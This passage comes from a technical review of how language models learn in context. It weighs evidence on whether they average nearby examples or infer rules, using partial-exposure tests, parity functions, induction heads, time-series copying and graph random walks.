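The number of columns mattered far more. When two-dimensional tasks were spread over 4 to 64 columns, each a random combination of the two original features, the model's accuracy fell quickly, while that of nearest-neighbour classifiers held steady or rose. The distances between points therefore still contained the information needed for classification, but the model did not use it. On the real datasets with higher dimensions, no standard classifier agreed with the model on more than 64.8% of predictions.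 The model's resemblance to a nearest-neighbour rule may thus be limited to inputs with very few columns.

### Paths between real words

In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) gave models inputs that lie between valid texts, whereas the experiments described so far changed the input from one valid text to another. The team tested six open models, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, without changing their weights.

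Their first method gives each token a duration $d_k$, which multiplies its attention weight:

$$\text{output} = \frac{\sum_k d_k\,e^{s_k} v_k}{\sum_k d_k\,e^{s_k}}.$$

The positions of later tokens shift to match the durations. When every duration is 1, this is ordinary attention. The researchers asked how many fruits appeared in "apple apple apple apple" and gradually reduced the duration of all four words. Llama 3's most probable answer changed from 4 to 3, then 2, then 1. Over 200 similar prompts, the six models produced on average 68% of the possible counts at some duration, compared with 26% if each had always given a single answer. This is less surprising given the formula, because four tokens with a duration of 0.25 have the same total weight as one ordinary token, so a model that estimates counts from attention weights would be expected to answer 1.

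In the second method, Marro and colleagues replaced a word's embedding with a point on the line between the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas". As the point moved towards "bananas", Llama 3's answer to whether the fruit was red changed gradually from yes to no, while its answer to whether it was a fruit stayed yes. When the question was about the fruit's most common colour, its answer near the middle of the line was "green", as it was for some of the other models. The researchers infer that these models represent a fruit between the two that is neither red nor yellow. However, apples and unripe bananas can both be green, so the answer may reflect a colour associated with both words.

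They also measured how steeply the answers changed on questions about 50 pairs of objects, moving from one object to the other in 40 steps. For each question, they divided the fastest rate of change in the answer's probability by the total range that probability covered. With the path's length set to 1, a steady change scores 1 and a jump between two adjacent steps scores about 40. The average score was 6.2, and the averages for individual models ranged from 5.0 to 9.3. So the answers mostly changed gradually, but with a fairly steep stretch somewhere along the path.

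On about 21% of the questions, the probability of "yes" or "no" also went at least 0.05 outside the range between its values at the two ends. An average of the two end values would stay within that range, so mixing two inputs is not the same as mixing their outputs. This result does not refute the neighbourhood account, because that account concerns the outputs of demonstrations and these prompts contained none.

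The experiments illustrate the second claim but provide little support for the third. The output of a network built from continuous operations must change continuously along any such path, whatever the network has learned. The tests also show that the intermediate answers are sensible and the changes moderate. But no real prompt contains a word halfway between "apples" and "bananas". A user's query contains one word or the other, and the model can give completely different answers to the two.

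### The order of the demonstrations

Sensitivity to the order of the demonstrations is a separate problem from steepness. A model's predictions could change very smoothly with the query under every order and still differ from one order to another. This would contradict the basic neighbourhood account, because order does not affect a weighted average. When Zhao and colleagues shuffled the same 32 demonstrations into five orders, Llama-3-8B's decision boundary was different each time.

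A defender can reply that position is part of the similarity score. Transformers do receive information about position, so the score of demonstration $i$ might be

$$s_i = -\frac{\lVert x - x_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} + b_i,$$

where $b_i$ is a bonus that depends on its place in the prompt. Suppose two demonstrations are equally close to the query, the first labelled +1 and the second −1, and the later one gets a bonus of 1. The weights are then 0.27 and 0.73, and the prediction is −0.46. Reversing the order gives +0.46. There is some independent evidence for such a bonus. When Pasten and colleagues altered digits in a string of 190 zeros, changes near the end affected the next prediction most and changes near the beginning had almost no effect.

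The reply keeps the weighted average as a description of what models do, but it weakens the reason to expect the average to be accurate. Continuity gives no reason to put extra weight on recent demonstrations. If the order is random, doing so moves weight to examples that are no closer to the query, and often farther away, which loosens the error bound.

A fixed bonus for recent demonstrations may also be too simple. In a text generator, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, and Castin and colleagues note that this makes attention depend on order even without position codes. The model's representation of a demonstration can therefore change with the ones before it, which alters the distances themselves. Bertsch and colleagues found that grouping demonstrations by label lowers accuracy. If a recency bonus causes this, the model's extra errors should mostly be labels from the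 end of the prompt, whereas errors caused by changed representations need not favour those labels.

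## Do models compare the query with examples or work out a rule?

If the distance a model computes between the query and a demonstration depends on the rest of the prompt, the model may be using the other demonstrations to work out which features of the query matter, which is a step towards finding a rule. Psychologists who study how people learn categories draw a similar distinction between exemplar-based generalisation, which relies on overall similarity to seen examples, and rule-based generalisation, which relies on a short rule that uses only the features that matter. A model that averages neighbours using a distance that counts every feature is exemplar-based.

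### The partial-exposure test

Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, drew on this research to design a test for machine learning systems. Each object has two features with two values each. The first feature is A or B, and the second is W or X. The learner sees three of the four combinations and has to label the fourth. In this version, the first feature is colour, the second is shape, and the labels are made-up words:

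| Object | Label | Features shared with the query |
|---|---|---|
| AX, red triangle | hib | shape |
| AW, red square | hib | none |
| BW, blue square | fep | colour |
| BX, blue triangle (the query) | ? | |

Colour explains all three labels, so a rule based on colour gives "fep" for the blue triangle. Overall similarity gives a tie, because the triangle shares one feature with a "hib" and one with a "fep".

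Dasgupta and colleagues compare this with a condition that leaves out AX. Triangles are then new, the query shares a feature only with BW, and both kinds of learner answer "fep". Adding AX should not change a rule-based learner's answer, but it creates a tie for an exemplar-based one. The drop in accuracy when AX is added therefore measures how exemplar-based the learner is. On a simple two-dimensional task, logistic regression with a straight boundary showed no drop, small neural networks showed a moderate one, and Gaussian processes showed a large one, especially with short length scales. People typically follow the rule.

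### Transformers on the test

Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, gave the test to 12-layer transformers trained from scratch. Each object was a list of 64 numbers, 32 for each feature. When the labels stayed the same throughout training, the model had to store them in its weights, and it always gave BX the label that the rule predicts. When the labels changed with every prompt, the model had to read them from the demonstrations. It gave BX the labels of AX and BW equally often, as an exemplar-based learner would.

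The training prompts may partly explain the second result. Each contained four objects of each of three kinds, and the query was always another object of one of those kinds. Chan and colleagues argue that these prompts favour neither strategy, since both give the right answer, but this also means the model did not need to learn more than matching to answer them.

A plain average of labels explains the tie less well than it seems to. To balance the labels, the researchers showed BW twice as often as AX, so a narrow average over individual demonstrations should put about two-thirds of its weight on BW's label. They report the same pattern when BW was not repeated, a case in which such an average would predict a tie. The model may therefore have compared the query with kinds of object rather than adding up individual demonstrations.

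Training the model on partial-exposure prompts in which BX always had BW's label removed the exemplar bias, and the model followed the rule on new prompts. But if the predictive feature always occupied the same half of the list, then to follow the rule the model only had to learn a distance that ignores the other half.

Chan and colleagues also tested language models with 1, 7 and 70 billion parameters, using sentences such as "a red triangle is hib". The baseline prompts contained only red triangles and blue squares, so colour and shape explained the labels equally well. Other prompts added red squares, labelled either "hib", so that only colour predicted the label, or "fep", so that only shape did. The largest model shifted towards the predictive feature in both cases, though not completely. The 7-billion-parameter model shifted less, and the 1-billion-parameter model answered much as it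 did on the baseline.

The shift in the largest model is hard to reconcile with a fixed distance. Let $a_c$ be the weight on demonstrations that share only the query's colour, $a_s$ the weight on those that share only its shape, and $b$ the weight on those that share neither. Adding red squares labelled "hib" changes the share of the weight on "fep" as follows:

$$\frac{a_c}{a_c + a_s} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{a_c}{a_c + a_s + b}.$$

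Since $b$ is positive, the share can only fall, but the model answered "fep" more often. An average over labels can produce this result only if the added demonstrations change the weights on the other demonstrations.

Chan and colleagues suggest that language contains many rule-like patterns and that only large models learn them. The experiment on synthetic prompts makes this plausible, but the trend with size is based on three models from 2022. Chan and colleagues also found that knowledge in the weights generalises by rule, but this may not extend to language models. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes evidence that these models turn made-up adjectives such as "friquish" into nouns by analogy with stored words, without applying a grammatical rule.

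### Do nearby examples replace the rule?

Contrary to Chan and colleagues, *MIRAGE* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) concludes that language models are poor at using rules and good at using neighbours. The researchers gave GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and two Llama models examples of hidden rules on lists of digits. One rule turns [A, B, C] into [B+C, B+C, C], so [3, 4, 7] becomes [11, 11, 7]. In separate tasks, the models had to state the rule and to apply it to a new list. With five examples of three-digit lists, GPT-4o stated the right rule 41% of the time and produced the right list 68% of the time, compared with 44% and 79% for Claude 3.5.

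The gap suggests that the models often answer without the rule, but doesn't prove it, because a model may use a rule it can't put into words. A second experiment varied the distance between the examples and the query. With five examples of five-digit lists, GPT-4o was right 84% of the time when every digit in the examples was within 1 of the corresponding digit in the query, 66% with random examples, and 49% when every digit differed by more than 1.

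Li and colleagues explain the benefit by continuity, arguing that a continuous function gives nearby inputs nearby outputs. Their formal statement is too weak to support this, because it requires only that the outputs for inputs near a point stay within some distance of each other, which is also true of any bounded function with jumps. Steepness matters too, since under a rule that multiplies a digit by 9, changing the digit by 1 changes the output by 9.

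Exact scoring is a bigger problem for the explanation. Suppose the prompt contains [3, 3, 7] → [10, 10, 7] and the query is [3, 4, 7]. Copying the neighbour's output gives 10 where the correct value is 11, so the whole answer counts as wrong. An average of several outputs would be exactly right only by luck. To get from 10 to 11, the model has to account for how the output changes with the input, which is closer to fitting a function near the query than to averaging outputs.

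The models also seem to use more than the nearest example. In one test with three examples, Li and colleagues altered one at random so that it broke the rule, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 66% to 15%. If GPT-4o had relied only on the nearest example, the change would have mattered about a third of the time, and accuracy would have fallen only to about 44%.

Their best evidence for local prediction is that success on one query did not always extend to distant queries. In one scenario, when GPT-4o answered the original query correctly after nearby examples, it was also right on over 90% of queries within 1 of it. In another, it was right on only about half of queries from the whole range. A model using the correct rule would be right on all of them. However, closely spaced examples also make the rule harder to identify. If a digit is 7 in every example, "copy this digit" and "write 7" fit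 equally well, and they give different answers only on distant queries.

### Rule finding in newer models

*Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) tested eight models on four games with hidden rules. Most did well on the ordinary rules, but on the unusual ones, models that reason at length before answering did worse than those that answer directly. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) cites a similar finding that chain of thought can make models worse at finding rules. According to *AdaExploreBench* (2026), earlier work found that models find rules less reliably when some examples are noisy.

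*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) takes a more favourable view, based on comparisons with people's answers on 112 logical rules. The researchers left 20 of the rules out of a model's tuning to check that it had not just learned shortcuts for particular rules. But people use both rules and similarity, so a close match to their answers does not show which one a model uses.

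A model that scores low on these tests may be applying a wrong rule, so low scores don't show that models use neighbours. Asking a model to state the rule in words has the weakness noted in Li and colleagues' work. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) addresses this weakness by scoring a model's description of a rule separately from how efficiently the model acts on the rule in a text game. The evidence so far suggests that language models can find many simple rules, often miss unusual ones and do better with examples close to the query. A useful next test would measure whether current models follow the rule in the partial-exposure test more reliably than the 70-billion-parameter model did.

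### When every neighbour has the wrong label

Similarity is uninformative in the partial-exposure test, but for some functions it is misleading. The parity of a bit string is 1 if it has an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise, so flipping any bit changes the parity. The string 000 has parity 0, and its three nearest neighbours, 001, 010 and 100, all have parity 1. If a prompt includes every string except the query, the query's nearest neighbours always have the wrong label.

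A wider neighbourhood does not help. The squared distance between two strings is the number of bits in which they differ, so a Gaussian kernel gives a string that differs in $j$ bits the weight $q^j$, where $q = e^{-1/(2\sigma^2)}$ lies between 0 and 1. Count a label as +1 if it is right for the query and −1 if it is wrong. Strings at an even distance have the right label and strings at an odd distance have the wrong one, so with $n$ bits the weighted total is

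$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}\binom{n}{j}(-q)^j = (1-q)^n - 1.$$

This is negative for every bandwidth, so kernel regression gets every query wrong.

Continuity doesn't guarantee that the nearest example has the same label as the query. Every function on bit strings is continuous, because different strings are at least 1 apart and so no other string lies within, say, 0.5 of the query. The Lipschitz bound doesn't guarantee it either, because it allows an error of 1 from the nearest example, which is the whole difference between the two labels.

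Parity is easy to compute with a rule that counts the ones. Even if the parity depends on only an unknown subset of the $n$ bits, each demonstration gives one linear equation modulo 2, and $n$ independent equations identify the subset. For the same reason, 20 demonstrations determine a linear function of 20 variables.

Neighbours become useful again when the label depends on only a few bits. With $k$ relevant bits out of $n$, the total is $(1-q)^k(1+q)^{n-k} - 1$. For two relevant bits out of ten, this is positive unless $q$ exceeds about 0.93, so neighbours give the right answer unless the neighbourhood is very wide. A string that differs from the query in one random bit has the same label as the query 80% of the time.

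### Boolean functions in the prompt

Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs*, trained transformers from scratch on functions like these, with a new function for every prompt. A conjunction gives 1 only if each of certain bits has a required value, and a majority function gives the most common value among certain bits. The table shows percentage accuracy on the last string in the prompt:

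| Function | Demonstrations | Nearest neighbours | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction, 28 bits | 69 | 81.3 | 100.0 |
| Majority, 28 bits | 99 | 67.8 | 91.5 |
| Parity of 2 bits out of 10 | 139 | 81.7 | 53.7 |
| Parity of 3 bits out of 20 | 139 | 55.3 | 49.1 |
| Parity of any subset of 20 bits | 139 | 49.2 | 50.6 |
| Nearest-neighbour labels, 10 bits | 99 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

On conjunctions and majorities, the transformer clearly outperformed the neighbour baseline. The relevant bits changed with every prompt, so a fixed distance could not have identified them. In the last row, the labels came from the nearest-neighbour rule, and the transformer learned to reproduce them perfectly.

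The most surprising result is for the parity of two bits out of ten. Copying neighbours would have given over 80% accuracy, and the architecture can learn to copy them, but the trained model did not learn to do this. Its accuracy was 53.7%, which is no better than it could achieve by ignoring the demonstrations, since guessing the label that most of the 45 possible two-bit parity functions give to the query is right about 55% of the time. These transformers therefore do not always fall back on averaging over neighbours when they fail to find a rule.

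Later work shows that training on a wider mix of functions can overcome the failure. *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) reports that a transformer trained only on two-bit parity made no progress in a million steps. One trained on six kinds of function together learned two-bit parity almost perfectly in about 3,000 steps and three-bit parity in about 5,000. This accuracy is well above what nearest-neighbour prediction achieves. However, there are only 45 two-bit functions, so the model may have learned all of them and used the prompt to recognise the right one.

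Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, ruled out that possibility by testing transformers on parity functions left out of training. Transformers that answered directly did only slightly better than chance, however many functions they had trained on. Those that wrote intermediate steps were nearly perfect after training on enough functions. The steps make the problem much easier because the first gives the value of one relevant bit and the next combines that value with the other relevant bit. The demonstrations also included these steps, so the model could identify the relevant bits one at a time.

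Bhattamishra and colleagues also report a result that averaging labels cannot explain, whatever distance measure is used. Some of their prompts began with a teaching sequence, which contains the fewest examples that can identify the function. For parity of two bits, the sequence is two strings, each with a single one in a relevant position and zeros elsewhere. Both strings have label 1, so any average of the labels is 1, although half of all queries should get 0. Transformers trained on such prompts were perfectly accurate as soon as the sequence ended. They must have worked out the function, or recognised it, from the positions of the ones.

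### Language models and the nearest-neighbour baseline

Pretrained language models resemble nearest-neighbour methods more closely. Bhattamishra and colleagues kept GPT-2's weights fixed and trained only new input and output layers. The model learned the nearest-neighbour task almost perfectly, and eight to ten of its attention heads put more than half of their attention on the nearest neighbour's label. A transformer with random fixed weights did little better than chance, so training on text must have given GPT-2 heads suited to this matching. The new input layer also learned to represent the strings, so the experiment doesn't show that GPT-2 would match bit strings written as ordinary text.

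In another experiment, which used ordinary text, GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA-2-70B received labelled bit strings with no information about the kind of function that produced the labels. On conjunctions and majorities of up to seven bits, all three did at least as well as the nearest-neighbour baseline, and GPT-4 slightly outperformed the baseline even with 15 bits. On sparse parity, the models were about as accurate as the baseline.

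Bhattamishra and colleagues state, however, that they have no evidence that the models use nearest neighbours. Short strings are also a weak test. There are only 32 five-bit strings, so if the examples are drawn independently, a prompt with 49 examples contains the query itself 79% of the time, and any method that looks up exact repeats does well. With seven-bit strings, the prompt contains the query 32% of the time.

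*In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* reports a comparable numerical test using functions drawn from Gaussian processes. It uses the expected error of copying the nearest neighbour as an upper reference point and the error of Gaussian-process regression as the lower limit. The language models' errors approached the lower limit, but this is not evidence that the models average nearby examples, because Gaussian-process regression can use negative weights.

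### Making a model infer the task first

Researchers sometimes blame neighbour comparisons for transformers' failures under distribution shift, since a model that infers the underlying function should be able to apply it anywhere. Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* by comparing ordinary transformers with two-part models. The first part compressed the demonstrations into a short vector. The second predicted the output from only that vector and the query, so it could not compare the query with the demonstrations. For a linear function $y = z^\top x$, the vector would ideally contain the coefficients $z$.

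Both designs were accurate on familiar data, with the ordinary transformers slightly ahead. When Mittal and colleagues drew the regression queries from a distribution three times as wide, all the models did much worse, though the ordinary transformers declined slightly less. On classification, and on reasoning tasks that combined familiar elements in new ways, both designs generalised fairly well and about equally.

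The two-part models had mostly found the right hidden variables. A linear readout could recover them from the short vector in most tasks, and editing the vector usually changed the predictions to match. The models failed because the second part had not learned to use the variables correctly on unfamiliar queries. When the researchers replaced it with the true formula, such as the dot product $z^\top x$, most of the errors under shift disappeared. The exception was nonlinear regression, where the hidden variables were the weights of a small neural network and were probably too hard to infer from the prompt.

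Poor extrapolation is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on neighbours, because models that could not use neighbours in this way extrapolated just as badly. The result also shows that a transformer can estimate a function well but evaluate it badly at the query, two steps that the function-fitting account tends to treat as one.

However, the regression tests changed only the queries and left the demonstrations as they were in training, so the hidden variables were no harder to infer. Inferring them explicitly might still help when the demonstrations differ from those in training.

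### Can a rule be neighbour prediction in a learned space?

A defender of the neighbourhood account can reply that these tests use the wrong distance. If only colour counts, the blue triangle is at distance 0 from the blue square, and copying the nearest label gives the rule's answer. If a model represents each bit string by the parity of its relevant bits, every string is at distance 0 from all strings with the same label, and a nearest-neighbour method can predict parity trivially. Dasgupta and colleagues describe rules and exemplars as opposite ends of a continuum, depending on how many features a learner uses, so by their measure a nearest-neighbour method that uses one feature is following a rule.

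The reply has some support, since attention can learn to ignore irrelevant directions, and Gao and Gao found heads that compare a single learned property of each sentence. But it can leave most of what needs explaining in the choice of distance. In the parity example, the representation already separates the inputs by parity, so the demonstrations only need to show which label goes with which of the two groups.

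The reply is testable only if the distance is defined independently of the answers it is meant to explain. Researchers could estimate the distance from a model's attention or internal vectors on one set of prompts, then use it to predict the model's answers, including its mistakes, on another. A single distance for all prompts fails for Chan and colleagues' largest model, because adding red squares shifted its answers towards colour or shape depending on how the squares were labelled. The distance must therefore depend on the labels in the prompt, and the reply needs to specify how. One natural option is to weight each feature by how well it separates the labels. This gives definite predictions, but choosing features by how well they explain the labels is itself a way of finding a rule.

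Editing the prompt is another test. If a model answers "fep" because it compares only colours, changing the red triangles in the prompt to red circles should make no difference, but relabelling the blue squares should change the answer. If the change to the triangles affects the answer, the model is using shape, and the proposed colour-only distance is wrong.

An average of the example labels cannot fall outside their range, whatever learned space the model uses to compare inputs. This is why the results with teaching sequences for parity rule out label averaging. Li and colleagues' digit lists would allow the same test on language models. If the correct number in some position is larger than every number in that position in the example outputs, a model that gets it right cannot have averaged those outputs.

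## When a model continues a sequence, does it copy what followed the closest earlier match?

The prompts so far have mostly listed inputs with their outputs. Ordinary text and time series aren't laid out this way, but each position in a sequence can be treated as an input-output pair, with the preceding tokens as the input and the next token as the output. A nearest-neighbour method would continue a sequence by finding the earlier stretch most similar to the latest one and predicting what followed it.

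### An induction head, step by step

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, uses the sequence ABCAB, which an induction head would continue with C. The head depends on another attention head in an earlier layer:

1. The earlier head attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. The C in third place now carries the information "comes after B".
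2. At the final B, the induction head gives high scores to tokens that carry the information "comes after B". The C gets the highest score.
3. The induction head copies the C, which raises its probability as the next token.

The first step is necessary because an attention score depends only on the two tokens it compares, and the C alone doesn't show that a B came before it. One-layer transformers therefore don't develop induction heads. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues tested this explanation in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) by letting each token's key vector mix in the previous token's key. With that change, even one-layer models became much better at using earlier text.

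### Approximate matches

Olsson and colleagues also proposed that large models contain a "fuzzy" or "nearest neighbor" version of the same mechanism. The current token A only has to resemble an earlier token A\*. If B\* followed A\*, the head promotes a token B that resembles B\*. In translation, for example, A\* and B\* could be consecutive English words, and A and B their French equivalents. This version can produce a word that never appeared in the prompt, so it does more than average the outputs shown.

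D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, give an exact formula for approximate matching of the input. Their two-layer circuit compares the last $k$ tokens with the $k$ tokens before each earlier position $s$. If $M_s$ of them match, the token $x_s$ gets a weight of $e^{\beta M_s}$. When every position in the stretch counts equally, the prediction is

$$P(\text{next token} = m) = \frac{\sum_{s:\,x_s = m} e^{\beta M_s}}{\sum_s e^{\beta M_s}}.$$

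This is kernel regression in which the distance between two stretches is the number of tokens that differ, and a larger $\beta$ narrows the neighbourhood. In ABCAB with $k = 2$, the latest stretch is AB. C followed an exact match, while A followed BC and B followed CA, which both differ from AB in both positions. With $\beta = 1$, C gets a probability of 0.79 and the other two get 0.11 each. With $\beta = 3$, C gets 0.995.

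Partial matches are useful when long exact matches are rare, but only if similar stretches tend to have similar continuations, much as averaging neighbours works only when the function changes slowly. D'Angelo and colleagues trained transformers on artificial sequences in which the next token depended on the previous $k$ tokens. Models without a start-of-sequence token relied on partial matches. Models with the token could also use it to add a constant to every token's count, which is best when different stretches have unrelated continuations.

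### Which model sizes the 2022 evidence covers

Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in models of every size. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Their evidence came from 34 transformers and is much stronger for the small ones:

| Models | Do induction heads contribute? | Do they account for most of it? |
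|---|---|---|
| Small, attention layers only | Strong causal evidence | Strong causal evidence |
| Small, with feed-forward layers | Strong causal evidence | Moderate causal evidence |
| Large | Moderate evidence, from correlations and analysis of the mechanism | Moderate evidence, from correlations |

The causal evidence comes from small attention-only models, where removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the improvement between the two positions. The researchers had no such experiments for their full-scale models and relied mainly on timing. In those models, induction heads appeared in the same early period of training in which the improvement rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4.

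The evidence for approximate matching in large models consisted of examples. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one head that copied random sequences also attended to the right words during translation. Another head matched phrases by type, so at "January bird" it attended mainly to "April fish" and not to "grey bird". It put about 65% of its attention on earlier phrases of the right type. The examples show that such heads exist, but they don't measure how much the model's answers depend on them.

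### What induction heads contribute in larger models

Later removal experiments support a narrower role for copying. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt found that function vector heads matter more than induction heads for learning from demonstrations, and they attribute much of the disagreement over which heads matter to the choice of measure. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the improvement in prediction between the 50th and 500th tokens more than removing function vector heads did. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, removing either kind of head had similar effects on accuracy in tasks with demonstrations. Many function vector heads also behaved like induction heads early in training, so copying may help models develop the more abstract mechanism.

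Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this possibility by discouraging copying during training. They trained two models with 1 billion parameters on the same text. For one model, the loss excluded every token that completed a pair already present in the context, about 32% of all tokens. This model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than the ordinary model's.

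The two models did about equally well on 34 tasks such as completing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt", with average accuracies of 19.5% for the model discouraged from copying and 20.6% for the other. When the demonstrations never contained the correct answer, the model discouraged from copying did better, with 22.1% against 15.1%. Models can therefore learn such tasks without strong copying, at least at this size. The model discouraged from copying still developed some weaker induction heads, so the experiment doesn't show that models can do without them entirely.

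Copying remains essential for repeating patterns. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial token sequences. A model with 3 billion parameters also got much worse but stayed above chance. Removing random heads had little effect on any of the models.

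*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) supports part of the "fuzzy" proposal. It describes "concept induction" heads that copy meanings and matter for translation, alongside heads that copy exact tokens. The evidence that models copy approximately is therefore stronger than it was in 2022, but the evidence that this accounts for most in-context learning is not.

### Copying from a time series

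Numbers in a series rarely repeat exactly, so copying them requires approximate matches. Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context Parroting*, describe a method that makes no use of a trained model:

1. Take the last $D$ values of the series.
2. Compare them with every earlier stretch of $D$ values, leaving out stretches that end within the last $D$ values, and find the one at the smallest Euclidean distance.
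3. Copy the values that followed that stretch. If the copy reaches the end of the series, start it again from the same place.

Matching several values helps when one value does not determine the state of the system. A pendulum passes through the same position moving left and moving right, and two successive positions show which way it is moving.

As an example, take the rule that doubles a number $x$ up to 0.5 and turns a larger one into $2 - 2x$. Starting from 0.217, it produces

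0.217, 0.434, 0.868, 0.264, 0.528, 0.944, 0.112, 0.224, 0.448.

With $D = 2$, the latest stretch is (0.224, 0.448), and the closest earlier one is (0.217, 0.434). The forecast therefore starts with 0.868:

| Step | Copied value | True value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.868 | 0.896 | 0.028 |
| 2 | 0.264 | 0.208 | 0.056 |
| 3 | 0.528 | 0.416 | 0.112 |
| 4 | 0.944 | 0.832 | 0.112 |
| 5 | 0.112 | 0.336 | 0.224 |
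| 6 | 0.224 | 0.672 | 0.448 |

### Why copying works for a while

The rule in the example is continuous, so nearby values have nearby successors. Its Lipschitz constant is 2, so after $h$ steps the error is at most $2^h$ times the initial distance. The close match keeps the forecast good for a few steps, but the rule keeps stretching small differences until the forecast is useless.

Chaotic systems behave in this way in general. On average, a small difference $\delta$ between two states grows like $\delta e^{t/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the system's Lyapunov time. It reaches a tolerance $\Delta$ after

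$$t = \tau \ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}.$$

Halving the initial distance therefore extends the useful forecast by only $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ Lyapunov times, however close the match already is.

A longer context improves the match at a rate that depends on the system's dimension. Chaotic systems keep returning to a limited set of states, called an attractor. If the attractor has dimension $d$, the number of past states within a distance $\epsilon$ of the current one is roughly proportional to $L\epsilon^d$, where $L$ is the length of the context. The nearest past state is then about $L^{-1/d}$ away, and the error of a one-step forecast shrinks at the same rate. With $d = 2$, halving that error takes four times as much context, and doubling the context extends the useful forecast by about 0.35 Lyapunov times.

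Zhang and Gilpin confirmed the relation for the copying method. Across chaotic systems, the measured exponent had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with $1/d$. They suggest that the relation could partly explain why language models' forecasts of such systems also improve as a power law in context length. But many methods improve as a power of the amount of data, so a language model whose exponent varied with $d$ in the same way would be stronger evidence.

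### How copying compares with trained forecasters

Zhang and Gilpin tested the method on 135 chaotic systems with three to six variables, using 20 starting points for each. They compared it with time-series foundation models, which learn from large collections of series and then forecast new ones without further training. These included the transformers Chronos, Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM, Time-MoE and Moirai, and a recurrent network called DynaMix. Each method received 512 values of one variable and forecast the next 300, which cover 10 Lyapunov times.

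Copying had the lowest forecast error and best reproduced the shape of the attractors. The next table gives results for five of the methods on data with 0.1% noise, with errors in standard deviations of the series:

| Method | Mean absolute error at one Lyapunov time | Valid forecast, in Lyapunov times |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0.233 | 2.17 |
| Chronos | 0.297 | 1.68 |
| Time-MoE | 0.377 | 0.92 |
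| TimesFM | 0.440 | 1.07 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 0.491 | 0.79 |

With 10% noise, the valid forecast from copying fell to 1.04 Lyapunov times, still the longest of the five methods. On four more complex systems, including turbulence and heart recordings, copying always ranked in the top three, but not always first. For turbulence, its mean absolute error over 50 steps was 0.403, compared with 0.382 for Moirai.

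Chronos was more accurate than copying when the context was short, partly because it can continue a local trend, whereas a copied forecast never leaves the range of values already seen. For example, given the series 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and $D = 1$, copying matches the final 5 with the 4 and forecasts 5 for ever. Copying also assumes that the system keeps following the same rule, so it fails when the series drifts or the system changes.

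### Do the forecasting models copy?

Copying did at least as well as these models on most of the tests, but that doesn't show that the models copy. Several models did worse than copying because their forecasts soon settled near the mean of the series, which is evidence that they weren't copying. Zhang and Gilpin link this behaviour to training on squared error. Once chaos has made the future unpredictable, forecasting the mean gives an expected squared error of 1 on their scale, while copying an unrelated value gives 2.

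The evidence for copying is stronger for Chronos. In one example, its forecast of a variable from the Lorenz system, a standard model of chaos, closely matched what had followed a similar stretch of the context. Zhang and Gilpin report that Chronos often forecasts chaotic systems this way. But its advantage on short contexts means it must also use other methods.

The proposed link with induction heads is an analogy, since these experiments did not examine any attention heads. A direct test would alter the values that followed the best match, leave the rest of the context unchanged, and check whether the forecast changed in the same way.

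### Random walks on a graph

A dispute about language models raises the same problem of inferring a method from accurate predictions. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) placed 16 unrelated words on a 4 × 4 grid and gave Llama-3.1-8B a long sequence of words generated by a random walk between neighbours. Any neighbour of the last word is a correct continuation, so they measured accuracy as the total probability the model gave to those neighbours.

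Accuracy rose as the walk got longer, and the model's internal vectors came to mirror the grid. Park and colleagues averaged the vectors for each word and plotted them along the two directions in which they varied most. Neighbouring words ended up close together. To measure this, they used the Dirichlet energy,

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2,$$

where $h_i$ is the average vector for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 for neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. They concluded that the model first infers the structure of the graph and then uses it to predict.

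*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. Any word that followed "apple" earlier in the walk must be one of its neighbours, so an induction head can give valid answers by recalling adjacent pairs. Removing the 32 strongest induction heads lowered accuracy from about 0.90 to 0.40, and removing the 32 strongest previous-token heads lowered it to 0.30. Removing 32 random heads lowered it only to about 0.85.

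The grid pattern could be a side effect of the previous-token heads. They add information about the preceding word to each word's vector, and in a random walk the preceding word is always a neighbour. Arditi gave each word a random vector $e_i$ and mixed in the average of its neighbours' vectors once:

$$\tilde{e}_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} e_j,$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours. The mixed vectors already formed a grid when plotted. The reason is easiest to calculate for words on a long ring, where each has two neighbours. The original random vectors have cosine similarities near 0. After mixing, the similarity is about 0.67 for neighbours, 0.17 for words two steps apart and 0 for words farther apart.

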